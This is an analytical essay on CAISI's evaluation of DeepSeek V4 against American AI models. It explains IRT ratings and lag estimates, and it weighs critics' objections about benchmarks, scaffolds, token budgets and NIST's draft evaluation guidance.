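|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | ±28 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | ±27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 800 | ±28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | ±46 |

On this scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% chance means odds of 9. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are about 12 times as high (3^(460/200)). The July report describes the scale as a factor of 10 for every 400 points, which would make them 14 times as high, but the two figures differ only because of rounding.

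Twelve times the odds doesn't mean twelve times as many solved tasks. The effect on the percentage depends on how hard the task is:

| V4's chance | V4's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 50% | 1 | 12 | 92% |
| 90% | 9 | 108 | 99% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of these three kinds of task, V4 would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 83%. Their actual scores were similar on PortBench (44% and 78%) and ARC-AGI-2 (46% and 79%). The model also fits the near ties in mathematics, where V4 solves almost all of the problems, leaving little room for a higher score.

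The single rating fits the other benchmarks less well. If GPT-5.5's odds were 12 times V4's on every task, GPT-5.5 would typically score well over 90% on a benchmark where V4 scores 74%. It scored 79% on FrontierScience and 81% on SWE-Bench Verified. The rating is a compromise between domains where GPT-5.5 is far ahead and domains where it is slightly ahead.

The formula also can't account for a model with an unusual mix of strengths. CAISI used the simplest version of IRT, which describes each task only by its difficulty, so a model with a higher θ must have a better chance on every task. Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above V4, so it should also be ahead in mathematics, but V4 scored higher on all three mathematics tests. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts well. Those are reasonable grounds for using it to predict results across a broad set of tasks, but the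 mathematics scores are a better guide than the rating for someone choosing a model for mathematics.

IRT is more useful where results are missing. GPT-5.4 mini averages 72.8% over eight benchmarks, slightly above V4's 72.1% over nine. But V4's average is lowered by its 46% on ARC-AGI-2, for which GPT-5.4 mini has no score. On the eight benchmarks with scores for both models, V4 leads by 75.4% to 72.8%. IRT accounts for the difficulty of the tasks each model attempted, and it puts V4 ahead by 51 points, a lead barely small enough to be due to chance. V4 was also cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks in CAISI's cost comparison, which counted only tasks that both models solved.

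The estimate for the hacking challenges probably works similarly. Other models' results show how difficult each challenge is, V4's results on the challenges it attempted show its ability, and the formula predicts its results on the rest. This corrects for V4 having attempted an unusually easy or hard subset. But CAISI doesn't say how many challenges V4 attempted, and the estimated score has no standard error, even in the July report.

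*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) also argues that IRT handles missing results better than averaging does. Its evidence comes from data simulated with an IRT formula, which favours the method, as the paper acknowledges. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data that the usual estimation methods were designed for. A school exam may have thousands of students and a few dozen questions, whereas CAISI had 35 models and many hundreds of tasks. Some of those models are also successive versions from one company.

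### Two months, three to six, or eight

CAISI estimated how many months V4 was behind American models by finding ones of similar ability. In its own measurements, V4 was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. When CAISI used DeepSeek's published results instead, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

DeepSeek was more modest in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which places V4 slightly below GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks and estimates that it trails the best models by about three to six months. In DeepSeek's internal tests on tasks that need tools and many steps, V4 performed close to Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore agree that V4 is weaker on such tasks than on short questions, but they disagree about how much this should count.

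Some American commentators thought V4 was further behind than DeepSeek admitted, but these are opinions rather than measurements. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap feels larger than three to six months. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, McGuire judges that the model is not competitive with the American frontier. He also takes V4 as evidence that US export controls are working, so he isn't a neutral observer.

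CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, so it could not run many benchmarks and publish only those with the widest gaps. Selecting results that way can support almost any conclusion. DeepSeek made no comparable commitment and chose which results to report, as developers usually do.

But a list fixed in advance can still be one-sided. CAISI's suite doesn't test translation, summarization, Chinese writing or very long documents. DeepSeek reports that V4 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with inputs of up to a million tokens, and including such tests would presumably have reduced the measured gap. Leaving them out is defensible if the aim is to track abilities that matter for security and research, but the result is then a comparison of those abilities, not a general ranking of chatbots.

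The lag also varies by domain. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the overall ability of a model six months older but the cybersecurity ability of one only four months older. Before V4 appeared, Lambert (2026) had argued in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that expressing the gap as a single number hides which abilities the models have.

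### What the critics object to

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of the newsletter Interconnects, Brand and Lambert (2026) trace the large difference in ratings to the same three benchmarks and criticize each. CAISI ran V4 on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond, nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Brand and Lambert point to Epoch AI's capabilities index, which also uses IRT but on other benchmarks. In that index, the gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

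The complaint about ARC-AGI-2 is the weakest of the three. CAISI averaged over tasks for every model, so its scores are comparable with each other even though they don't match the official ones. The other two complaints are harder to answer, because the estimated hacking score comes from a benchmark that can count heavily in the overall result, and readers can't check the PortBench results themselves.

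Trust is a problem because CAISI belongs to the government of one of the competitors and works closely with the American companies. When it announced its draft benchmark guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI said the draft reflects its experience of partnering with leading US AI organisations. ollin, a Hacker News user, took the results to mean that V4 is well tuned for public benchmarks and less capable on unseen tasks. But ollin also offered a less charitable reading, that the US government had found US models to be best on tests only the US government can run. A tester can tilt a result without falsifying anything, by looking harder for bugs when one side's score is surprisingly low. ollin would not be surprised if a Chinese-led test reached the opposite conclusion.

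This objection applies fully only to PortBench. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a private foundation, and the July report lists CTF-Archive, the set of hacking challenges, as a public benchmark. V4's weights are also public, so other testers can repeat its CTF-Archive run. Repeating GPT-5.5's run would be harder if CAISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off. Without PortBench, V4 would still be more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on two benchmarks, so bias in PortBench alone could not explain CAISI's conclusion. A testing institute in a third country could settle most of the remaining doubt by running PortBench under a confidentiality agreement.

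The July report doesn't address the critics, but it adds some details missing from the May evaluation, including standard errors, the token weights and a fuller account of the fitting.

### Does one scaffold suit every model?

Brand and Lambert have a more general objection, which they also apply to Epoch AI's index. They think a simple loop with a fixed number of tokens doesn't show what the models can do. Developers train their models to work in particular scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and people who program with the models usually use those scaffolds. Brand and Lambert want each model tested in its preferred scaffold with its own prompts, which amounts to a best-effort comparison.

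Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold on one coding test changed the score by up to 11 points for one model and 15 for another. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by only seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, so a different scaffold could plausibly erase or double that lead. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Changes as large as those Epoch AI found could not close the 34-point gap on PortBench, though PortBench may be more sensitive to the scaffold than Epoch AI's test.

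It is also unclear which models would benefit most from better scaffolds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 would get their developers' own tools too, which might raise their scores more than V4's. Brand and Lambert disagree about how close open models are to closed ones in real use, and Brand thinks they are closer.

A token budget can also favour one model over another. A model that solves a task in few tokens may never reach the limit, while one that tries many approaches that fail will run out. That is fair if the buyer pays by the token. Someone who wants to know whether a model can solve the task at all would need to raise the budget until the scores stop improving.

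The July report shows how much a developer's advice can affect a model's score. Z.ai supplied a prompt for mathematics problems with instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI used it and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 averages 97.3% on the three mathematics tests, just ahead of V4's 96.4%, but without it GLM-5.2 would be behind. V4 apparently never got the Z.ai prompt, because its scores are the same as in May, before GLM-5.2 came out. Part of the benefit may come from easier marking, since the prompt has the model put its final answer in a labelled place.

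### The official guidance

NIST published a draft of its own advice, *NIST AI 800-2*, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The international network's July document still cites the draft version. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and reporting the results. Its principles include comparability across models, relevance to real use and control of costs, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). It advises evaluators to publish confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

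These principles can conflict. Using the same scaffold for every model makes their results comparable, but the test is less relevant to real work if nobody uses that scaffold. A larger budget may reveal more ability, but it makes the test more expensive.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from a group at Princeton University, quotes the draft's warning that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format or task conditions, even though these can shift the results. This warning applies to CAISI's own ratings. The margin of 28 points around V4's rating of 800 probably covers chance variation in the tasks and answers, but not the effect of using another scaffold or set of benchmarks.

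The Princeton group mainly asks NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal. It tested 14 models, running every task five times, and recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement. If a model always fails on the same tasks, its owner can avoid using it for them, but the owner can't do that if the model fails on different tasks each run.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United States, deals most directly with the choice between same-input and best-effort comparisons. Its rule is to score every model in the same way, but to standardise prompts and settings only as strictly as the purpose of the comparison requires. If models are graded differently, the grading may account for a difference in their scores. If the aim is to learn what a model can do, a prompt that works badly for that model reveals little.

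By this standard, CAISI's identical scaffold is suitable for measuring how models perform with ordinary tools and a fixed budget. It is less suitable for finding the most each model can do, which CAISI seems to have wanted when it switched off safeguards and chose the highest reasoning effort. Brand and Lambert's proposal is better for finding that maximum, but it would make it harder to tell how much of a model's lead comes from its scaffold.

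To keep tuning apart from the final test, the International Network suggests dividing a benchmark into three parts with no items in common:

| Part | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory set | 2 to 5 items | trying things out by hand and reading the replies |
| Tuning set | 70 to 80% of the items | comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation set | 20 to 30% of the items | one final test for the published score |

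The evaluator should also record every setting tried and discarded, so that others can see whether one model got more attempts than another.

The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of items in each part matters more. On a short benchmark, the rule leaves very few items for the final score. If an evaluator keeps a quarter of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions for reporting, the standard error for a model that gets 90% right rises from 2.1 points to 4.3. OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 problems, so the evaluation set would have six to nine. For a test that short, it is better to tune the prompts on problems from an earlier competition and keep all 30 for the published score.
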